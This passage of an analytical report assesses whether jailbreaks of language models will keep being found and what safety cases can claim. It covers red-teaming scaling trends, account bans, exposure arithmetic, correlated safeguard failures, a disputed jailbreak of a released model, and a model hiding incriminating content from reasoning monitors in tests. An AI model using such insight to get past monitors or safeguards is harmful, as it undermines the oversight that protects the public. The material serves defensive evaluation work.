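This rules out a general method for building prompt filters that need little compute and work for every possible model, but it doesn't show that any commercial model has the weakness. Ball and colleagues constructed a model for the proof and accept that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that flaws which look artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from users of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform. That is a good reason to take the weakness seriously, but a forecaster can't use one example to estimate how likely it is in a commercial model.

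A second theorem describes a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But the theorem applies only where harm is hard to recognise, as in Ball and colleagues' example of a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain clients.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe and that defenders need access to its internal workings. The developer of a hosted model already has this access, and some classifiers read the model's internal state. But Adam Gleave of FAR.AI warns in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that such classifiers can make separate layers of defence fail together, because they depend on the same internal signals as the model.

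### Attackers who can run out of money or accounts

The theorems in all three papers concern whether a suitable prompt or plan exists. None of them models an attacker who has a limited budget or can lose an account for trying. The theorems therefore support the view that some jailbreak will always exist, which hardly anyone disputes for current models. They should barely change a forecast about whether someone can find a universal jailbreak for less than $14,000.

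Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of getting the attacker's account banned. An attacker who needs 200 attempts has a 1.8% chance of finishing without a ban. If they can open a new account and continue where they left off, they will lose about four accounts. That costs almost nothing if accounts are free and about $2,000 if each one requires a $500 deposit that the attacker forfeits when banned.

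Gleave considers bans weak at present because banned users can easily get another account. He suggests a minimum deposit, which would raise the cost of replacing accounts without requiring proof of identity. The developer can change this cost at any time, and the theorems don't help predict it.

### Attack success and the capability gap

The best evidence that the pattern might change comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI models attacking other AI models in more than 600 pairings. The attackers were open-weight models that no longer refused to take part, and the 29 targets included commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For each of 50 harmful requests, the attackers used four public methods that imitate human testers, including PAIR and Crescendo. An attack on a request counted as successful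 if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and the study used the best method's result for each pairing.

The more capable attackers did better, and the more capable targets generally held up better. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and defined the gap between attacker and target as

gap = ln[a/(1 − a)] − ln[t/(1 − t)]

where a and t are the two models' scores as fractions. For most targets, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

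success rate = 1/(1 + exp(−(k × gap + b)))

A curve fitted to one family of open-weight models also roughly predicted the results for the commercial models.

The team then used the median values, k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, to forecast how well people would do against future models. They assumed a human tester would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. Putting different target scores into the formula gives the following rates.

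| Target's score on MMLU-Pro | Forecast success rate for a human tester |
|---|---|
| 60% | 91% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% (equal to the human) | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that human testers will become less effective as models overtake them. The direction is plausible, but the figures for the most capable models deserve little confidence. Raising the test score from 95% to 98% cuts the forecast by a factor of almost five, and a difference that small near the top of a test may reflect a few badly written questions more than how hard a model is to fool.

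The forecast also assumes that the four methods remain representative of what attackers can do. In the same study, stronger methods shifted the curve so that attacks kept working against more capable targets. Discovering a better attack family would do the same, so the forecast isn't evidence that such discoveries will stop. Unlike the automated attackers, people also reuse a trick that worked on one request when they move to the next. A low success rate on separate requests doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak that a patient expert could find.

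The outlook is different for attackers who use AI. UK AISI cites estimates that open-weight models trail the best commercial ones by four to eight months. If a freely available attacker model scores 85% and the newest commercial target scores 90%, the formula gives a success rate of 17%. That rate stays the same as both models improve, provided the gap, as defined above, doesn't change. But a target that stays in use without improvement becomes easier to attack as newer attacker models are released. A freely available attacker that scored 95% would have a 62% success rate against the same 90% target.

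### Why UK AISI found almost no link

UK AISI plotted models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, against the average success rate of attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Panfilov and colleagues reported a much higher R², 0.83, between a target's capability and the highest success rate against it.

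Part of the difference comes from what each group measured. UK AISI averaged over a selection of attacks that people devised in a competition about AI agents, while Panfilov and colleagues used the most successful of their automated attacks on each target.

The more important difference is probably how much safety work the developers had done. The R² of 0.83 excludes four early Llama models, which were much more robust than their capability would predict. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually intensive safety training, and found that later Llama models returned to the general trend. Excluding the four models makes sense for studying capability, but it also removes some of the clearest evidence that safety work matters.

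An invented example shows how both findings can be right. The table gives the success rate of the same attacks on four models.

| Invented example | Little safety work | A lot of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable model | 60% | 15% |
| More capable model | 40% | 8% |

In each column, the more capable model is harder to attack. Across all four models, however, capability accounts for only 11% of the variation in attack success rates, while safety work accounts for 87%. Someone who compared only the more capable model with little safety work (40% success rate) and the less capable model with a lot (15%) would conclude that capability makes models easier to attack.

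UK AISI also attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to developers' effort on them. Davies draws the same conclusion in his talk, but from the same R², so the talk isn't separate evidence. UK AISI adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret messages that a weaker monitor can't. This is a practical version of the mismatch in Ball and colleagues' proof, and it doesn't require a time-lock puzzle.

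A developer's past spending on safeguards and its plans for the next model are better guides for forecasting robustness than the next model's expected test scores. Capability is more useful for comparing models with similar safety training. Even then, a much more capable model may not be more robust if the developer leaves the monitors unchanged.

### Spending more computing power on attack and defence

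Capability changes over time, and attackers and defenders can also use more computing power. According to Panfilov and colleagues, a 2025 study by Howe and colleagues concluded that attackers gain more from extra computing power than defenders gain by using it for adversarial training.

Suppose that whenever attackers spend ten times as much, a developer has to spend 32 times as much on training to keep the attacks' success rate the same. If attackers raised their spending from $100 to $10,000, the developer's training bill would rise about a thousandfold. A developer couldn't keep that up for long, so if Howe and colleagues' finding holds for the largest models, adversarial training alone is unlikely to end the pattern.

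But the finding describes how the balance changes as both sides spend more, not which side is ahead at today's spending. A developer may start with a budget thousands of times larger than a typical attacker's. It can also use compute in other ways, such as having the model reason more before it answers, which Zaremba and colleagues found in 2025 was associated with fewer successful attacks. Classifiers, monitoring and bans add protection that a comparison of attacks with adversarial training leaves out.

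### When AI does the searching

Rando and colleagues argued that language models are hard to defend partly because there are too few strong automatic attacks to train against. AI attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red could reduce that shortage. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which two sides improve by competing. GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful attack, and the models defending against it earned rewards for resisting and for finishing their tasks. Without the reward for finishing tasks, a defending model could win by refusing everything.

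Training an attacker and a defender together keeps producing new attacks, but the technique is still developing. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to do this with a training method that earlier researchers had found unstable for this purpose. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that such training can also help against held-out attackers.

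Automation also helps attackers. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents that started from a library of known methods found new attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

Developers have some advantages over outsiders who attack a hosted model. Before release, they can run an automated attacker, give it inside information and let it make unlimited attempts without being banned.

The number of weaknesses attackers find depends on how many the developer misses and what share of those the attackers find. Suppose a product has 40 weaknesses, the developer finds and fixes 90% of them before release, and attackers find 20% of the rest. On average, attackers will find 0.8 weaknesses. If automation raises the developer's share to 95% and the attackers' share to 50%, the average rises to 1.0, even though the developer misses half as many. Attackers will find fewer if they tend to look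 in the same places as the developer's own tools, because the developer will already have fixed most of the weaknesses there.

Automation will also make the discovery rate harder to interpret. If developers find most new families privately and block them before release, the public count could fall even though the models have as many weaknesses as before. The count could also jump if attackers get better tools first, because searching would take less effort.

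### What OpenAI, Gleave and *AI 2027* expect

The most optimistic expectation appears in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Panfilov and colleagues cite it for the view that AI systems will become impossible to jailbreak, and note that it offers no empirical evidence for this. They think their own results point that way for attacks like those of human testers. But their curve is a sigmoid, so even taken at face value it gives a success rate that keeps falling but never reaches zero. If Wolf and colleagues' assumptions hold, some prompt will always elicit bad behavior from a model that is still capable of it.

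The layered safeguards in OpenAI's safety case for GPT-5.6 make sense only if the company expects some of them to fail sometimes. The company could also expect jailbreaks to take much more effort in the future.

Gleave has moved closest to that expectation. He has studied adversarial robustness for a decade and spent most of that time doubting that anyone would solve it, but he told Cognitive Revolution that the problem now seems "defense dominant with the right technologies". His claim covers only misuse in which a model gives detailed help with a harmful request over many exchanges. The jailbroken model has to understand the harmful goal and keep working on it through thousands of words without any monitor noticing, whereas an attack on an image classifier needs only one wrong label.

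His change of mind carries some weight, partly because FAR.AI tests these products itself. He estimates that breaking OpenAI's or Anthropic's models takes a determined expert weeks. UK AISI often needed only hours for GPT-5.6, but its testers had inside information. His optimism doesn't extend to open-weight models, which FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break. He is also pessimistic about fields such as cybersecurity, where a wide safety margin would block too much ordinary programming.

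Gleave would first choose a monitor that reads the model's reasoning as a defence, because a jailbroken model usually still describes the harmful task there. Greater capability may weaken this defence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control what appears in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show how often a jailbroken model would hide its reasoning in ordinary use. But they are a reason not to assume that a monitor that catches most jailbreaks today will work as well on the next model.

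## What a safety case can claim about unknown attacks

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone knows if people will stop finding jailbreaks. They can support that decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. The first is that the model lacks the skill to help with serious harm. If the model has that skill, the developer needs the second, which is that safeguards keep people from misusing it. Unknown jailbreaks threaten only the second kind.

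Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through such an argument for an imaginary developer. Its main claim is that an AI assistant doesn't raise expected harm of a certain kind above a threshold T, which could be a number of deaths or an amount of damage per year. To support this, the developer argues that:

- the assistant could exceed T only by helping novices along one known route to harm;
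- help along that route stays below T while the safeguards and response policies are working;
- the developer will keep them working for as long as the assistant is available.

A novice here is someone with little experience in the field and less than $30,000. The developer has to show that it would notice a new weakness in the safeguards and respond before expected harm passed T, but not that the safeguards have no unknown weaknesses.

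The example follows the five steps in UK AISI's *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation* (February 2025). A developer states what the safeguards must prevent and who might attack them, documents the safeguards, tests them, plans how to reassess them after release, and then argues that the evidence is sufficient. Clymer and colleagues also take much of their advice on red teams from this guidance. Testers should have at least the access and resources of the expected attacker. They should be paid more when they succeed, and they should not own shares in the developer, because shareholders could profit from a launch that the testers' findings might delay.

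### How red-team effort becomes a risk estimate

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole route to harm. Each tester tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many the tester has completed over time. A grader scores every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards.

Being banned would keep interrupting the testers, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. Testers keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their score whenever they would have been banned. A second team finds out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. This is a practical way to include bans, which provide much of the protection, in the test results.

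The developer then puts the results into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Let p_pre(t) be an attacker's chance of success after t days with an unprotected assistant, Q the number of requests they make per day, and E(r) the extra time they need to get r requests past the safeguards. The chance of success with the safeguards, p_post, follows from

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker therefore reaches the same chance of success as before, but later, and some give up first. Expected annual harm is

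R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, and f(t) the distribution of how long attackers persist. In the simplified example below, there are ten attempts a year, and an attacker who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success.

| Situation (invented example) | Days of work needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
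|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 150 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 5% | 0.05 |

With the safeguards, the assistant adds 0.03 successes a year instead of 0.38. If each success did $1 billion of damage, the assistant would add $30 million a year to expected damage, which the developer would compare with T.

Only the figure of 60 extra days comes from red-teaming. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' patience, and small errors matter. If 10% of attackers rather than 5% would persist for 90 days, the added successes would rise from 0.03 to 0.08. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and recommend cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms. The model is most useful for showing which estimate a disagreement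 depends on.

### What triggers a response

The imaginary developer follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if estimated risk is below T. For months after release, its testers keep searching for jailbreaks, including by checking social media and buying them on black markets. If the model predicts that risk will pass T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

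A new attack family triggers a response only if it reduces the time testers need to jailbreak the model, which raises the risk estimate.

To check whether responding within a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless. Risk rises gradually because attackers still have weeks of work to do. In their example, risk takes three months to pass T, so a developer who responds within one month does so well before then. The one-month figure and the model's settings are illustrative.

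The paper's most useful idea for handling unknown attacks is that the developer assumes the worst about the next universal jailbreak and calculates how long it has to react. The developer therefore doesn't have to predict when that jailbreak will appear or how it will work.

Some of the assumptions are less cautious. The simulation holds the number of attempts constant, although a widely shared jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. The month begins only when the developer notices the problem. The argument also works only for harm that takes a long time to cause. If a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, a month would be far too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.

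### Four claims, from weakest to strongest support

This table lists claims a developer could make about attacks that nobody has found yet, ranging from one that no evidence can support to one that good evidence could support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak exists | A proof that covers every possible input | One working example |
| No universal jailbreak costs attacker Y less than X | Failed adaptive searches by testers at least as capable as Y, with budgets many times X | One cheaper success, or a published jailbreak that Y can copy |
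| The developer will detect and patch a new one within Z days | Dated records of past cases, and tests with planted jailbreaks | One that stayed open longer, or a variation that gets past the patch |
| One jailbreak is not enough for severe harm | Tests of the remaining safeguards by someone who already has a jailbreak, and an estimate of how long the harm takes | A jailbreak that gets past every layer for long enough |

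The claim that no jailbreak exists is false for current models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. In reports from November 2026, the figure was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

The claim about cost is testable, but it needs more searching than developers may expect. If testers spend S dollars and find nothing, the rule of three allows a success rate of up to 3/S per dollar, so an attacker with X dollars has a chance of at most

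1 − exp(−3X/S)

Keeping this below 5% requires S to be almost 60 times X. For a novice with $30,000, people at least as efficient as the novice would have to spend about $1.75 million searching without success. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a floor of about $14,000 for the two strongest models, which is much weaker evidence. That floor is the average cost of a success at the highest success rate consistent with the failed search, 3/S per dollar, so it equals S/3. Putting X = S/3 into the formula gives 1 − exp(−1), so someone who spent that much could still have up to a 63% chance of success.

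The claim about patching depends on the developer's conduct, which outsiders can seldom check. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for updating safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act at all. To get better evidence when real cases are rare, Clymer and colleagues suggest that after a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer make many variations, give each to a different tester, and measure how well patching stops them.

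The claim about harm is the easiest to support, because it can stay true even if people keep finding universal jailbreaks. However, it depends on how long a jailbreak remains usable and on whether the other layers of defense still work once an attacker has one.

### How much of the year a system is exposed

Suppose people find four new universal jailbreaks a year and each stays open for an average of 10 days. That makes 40 days out of 365, or 11%, less a little for overlaps. If the jailbreaks appear at random times, with n per year and an average exposure time of d days, then

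share of the year exposed = 1 − exp(−n × d/365)

which gives about 10%. Cutting the average to 3 days reduces it to about 3%.

| Situation (invented example) | Total days open | Share of the year exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Four a year, open for 10 days each | 40 | 10% |
| Four a year, open for 3 days each | 12 | 3% |
| Eight a year, open for 3 days each | 24 | 6% |
| Four at 3 days, but half of all patches miss a variation | 24 | 6% |
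| Four at 3 days, plus a private one open for 180 days | 192 | 41% |

A developer who patches quickly can offset a rising discovery rate. In the third row, people find twice as many universal jailbreaks as in the first, but the system is exposed for less of the year.

In the fourth row, each patch has a 50% chance of missing a variation, which then keeps working for another 3 days until the next patch. This doubles the average exposure time. UK AISI expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to find jailbreaks similar to the ones OpenAI had fixed, so a developer should keep counting exposure time after the first patch.

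The private jailbreak distorts the calculation most. The developer's records would show only the other four cases, which averaged 3 days, while the average over all five was 38 days. If an attacker saves a jailbreak for a better model, or uses it too sparingly to set off an alarm, the developer has no record of it to include in the average.

A developer who learns of a jailbreak can find some of these cases by searching stored conversations for earlier uses. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly for research on jailbreaks. But unless a developer keeps suspicious conversations for longer, such a search can't find uses more than 30 days old. An average duration based on it will be too low if some jailbreaks last for months.

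The same amount of exposure also creates less risk of slow harms than of fast ones. Suppose an attacker needs 30 days of help, can pause without losing progress, and learns of every new jailbreak immediately. They would finish in about nine months with the 40 days of access a year in the first row, and in two and a half years with the 12 days in the second. An attacker who needs only one afternoon could succeed in either case.

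### When several layers miss the same attack

If three safeguards each miss 10% of jailbreaks, and they fail independently, only 0.1% of jailbreaks will get past all three. But suppose 2% of jailbreaks rely on something none of the three can detect, and each safeguard still misses 10% overall. About 2% will then get past all three, twenty times as many. A developer who tests each safeguard separately would measure 10% in both cases. The developer can distinguish the two cases only by testing the whole system with attacks that already beat one safeguard.

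Failures can also persist from one exchange to the next. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that its monitors caught 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases and 94.8% of biological ones in deliberately difficult test sets. If the cybersecurity monitor's misses were independent, an attacker would have a 0.7% chance of getting three harmful exchanges past it. If an attack that works once keeps working, the chance stays at 19%. A universal jailbreak is by definition closer to the second case.

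OpenAI takes some precautions against its safeguards failing together. For biology, it trains the model to refuse, and this training is separate from its classifiers and later checks. Several kinds of classifier can also flag a conversation as it happens. But in the standard monitoring system, one AI model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, makes the final decision to block. An attack that fooled this model could get past real-time blocking no matter how many classifiers had flagged it. The remaining defenses would be refusal training and action against the account.

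### OpenAI's case for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI doesn't claim that GPT-5.6 has no jailbreaks. It considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model.

OpenAI says it wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to discover a jailbreak. It doesn't specify how much time and effort, or which attackers it means, so no test result could contradict the claim. UK AISI often needed only hours, and OpenAI doesn't report how much longer someone without inside information would take.

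OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, and fixed everything that four private firms found in more than a month of testing. It also has a rapid-response team. But a reader can't calculate exposure without detection and patch times.

Most of the argument therefore rests on the claim that one jailbreak isn't enough to cause harm. For biology, OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, specific help with problems at many stages, so that frequent refusals or bans would slow them down considerably. This is plausible, and it fits the slow routes to harm that Clymer and colleagues had in mind.

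The reasoning is weaker for cybersecurity, where OpenAI's argument about rising costs applies only if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. Some of UK AISI's jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The remaining barriers to an attacker with such a jailbreak are monitoring across conversations, action against accounts and the difficulty of the attack itself. OpenAI describes how it escalates suspicious accounts but doesn't report how long a jailbroken account usually stays active, which would help the argument more than another 100,000 hours of automated search.

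OpenAI's public text summarises a longer internal report and leaves out details that could help attackers. The company's safety advisers may have seen the missing figures. Outsiders have only the published evidence, which supports a claim of substantial friction but not the card's statement that safeguards "will still stop the model from allowing severe harm".

OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its tests support that claim, but a comparison between models can't show that risk is below a threshold, especially since Astra is also the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, the company's highest level of cybersecurity capability. If a new model were half as likely to be jailbroken but tripled the chance that an attacker who jailbroke it would succeed, the risk would rise by 50%.

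Two of the changes for Astra are more relevant to unknown attacks than its refusal scores. OpenAI made its safeguards better at using context from several conversations, and it trained the model to refuse more when an account looks risky. Both depend partly on what a user has done before, so they could help even against an unfamiliar jailbreak. They would do less against an attacker who finds the jailbreak elsewhere and then uses an account with no suspicious history.

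### What people disagreed about in the Fable 5 dispute

In the June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5, people judged the same model by different claims. A hacker known as Pliny announced the first public jailbreak soon after launch. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that it had no evidence of anyone bypassing its strongest safeguards to get truly dangerous content. Bypassing the model's own refusals is easier than bypassing both the refusals and the separate classifiers.

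When the government imposed export controls after Amazon's report, Anthropic said that the official letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It argued that withdrawing models over such findings, if applied as a general rule, would stop nearly all releases by leading developers.

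Anthropic's fuller account of June 30 made the finding look somewhat more serious, because it said that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. It also reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

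Others judged the result more harshly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) says that within days people bypassed the guardrails meant to keep Fable 5 from creating cyberattacks. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks known to the testing group 0DIN worked on the day of release. The suspension cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum. 0DIN had counted 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8.

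These accounts are mostly compatible. Fable 5 had jailbreaks from the first day, and Anthropic had never claimed otherwise. The claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak still held. Anthropic has the better argument about the severity of what the Amazon report found, because help that eight other models can give adds little to an attacker's abilities. But Anthropic has a stake in the result and ran those comparisons itself. Hall's count also matters for the claim about patching, since attackers can use a known jailbreak immediately if it works at launch.

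The episode also gave some evidence about response times. Anthropic cut off all access on the day it received the order, and restored it with a new classifier 19 days later. A developer can therefore meet a one-month limit if it is willing to withdraw a product. But the government forced this withdrawal, so the episode doesn't show that a developer would withdraw a product voluntarily.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

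Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed measure of jailbreak severity. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed one modelled on CVSS, the standard system for scoring software flaws. The proposed measure grades a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

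Those criteria correspond closely to three of the four in the draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic published after restoring Fable 5. The draft shows how such a rating can work:

| Criterion in Anthropic's draft | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives even experts help they couldn't get from existing tools |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
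| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into a working attack takes little effort or skill with AI |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the rating stops at level 0. Raters may raise the final level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, but they may not lower it.

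By this standard, the jailbreak in Amazon's report would probably rate 0, given Anthropic's comparison with other models. That rating is defensible, but it isn't independent support for Anthropic's position, because Anthropic wrote the draft after the dispute.

The discoverability score also works better for publicly reported jailbreaks than for private attacks. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work scores 0 on this criterion, even if a criminal group is already using it. This matters for a safety case because a jailbreak like this is the most likely to stay unpatched for a long time.

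Severity ratings help with unknown attacks mainly by letting developers set deadlines in advance. A developer could promise to patch level 4 jailbreaks within a day and level 1 jailbreaks within a month, and calculate exposure separately for each level. Anthropic says it will begin preliminary mitigations for the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity. An outside rater would make such promises more credible, because the response period currently starts with the developer's own rating.

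### Anthropic's pause on releases

In November 2026 Anthropic stopped general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The decision resembles the first policy in Clymer and colleagues' example, under which a developer doesn't release an assistant whose estimated risk is too high.

A pause keeps the public from jailbreaking unreleased models, whatever attack families people discover in the meantime, but it doesn't protect models that are already available. It could also make the record of jailbreaks misleading, because fewer new models to attack may mean fewer reported jailbreaks even if the safeguards haven't improved. The best evidence for ending the pause would be a test result that Anthropic had specified beforehand.

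### A claim with an expiry date

A developer could combine the claims that evidence can support into one statement. The figures here are invented:

*Until March 31, 2027, for this version of the model and its safeguards, a novice with less than $30,000 has at most a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in biology. If anyone finds one, we will block it within 3 days of its first use in at least 90% of cases. A novice needs at least 30 days of the model's help to cause severe harm by the route we assessed. The model therefore adds less than T to expected annual harm.*

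To support the first sentence, the developer would have to spend the $1.75 million calculated above on unsuccessful searching. To support the second with 95% confidence, it would have to catch 29 out of 29 planted jailbreaks within 3 days (0.9^29 is just under 5%). Collecting that evidence from real cases alone, at four a year, would take more than seven years. The 29 must also differ in mechanism, since catching 29 versions of one trick would show only that the developer can catch that trick.

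The other 10% of cases can still account for most of the total exposure. With four universal jailbreaks a year, an average of 0.4 a year would miss the deadline. If each of those stayed open for 180 days, the system would be exposed for about 20% of the year, compared with 3% if the developer met the deadline every time. The calculation of T has to include these long exposures and the jailbreaks that people share with novices, who then don't need to find their own.

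The claim should lapse on its end date, or earlier if any of the following happens:

| Event | Part of the claim it undermines |
|---|---|
| The developer changes the model, adds a tool or loosens a safeguard | All of it, because the tests covered a different system |
| A tester with a novice's resources finds a universal jailbreak for under $30,000 | The limit on the chance of finding one |
| Stored conversations show more late detections than the claim allows | The 3-day deadline |
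| One jailbreak gets past layers that the developer had treated as independent | The deadline and the estimate of harm |
| Other tools shorten the rest of the route to harm | The 30 days |
| Continuous red-teaming stops | All of it, because nobody would notice the other events |

When the claim lapses, the developer should restrict access or support a new claim within a period it set in advance, such as the month in Clymer and colleagues' example. The discovery of a new attack family is not one of the events that make the claim lapse. The developer should test the system against the new family straight away, and the claim lapses only if the test produces one of those events.
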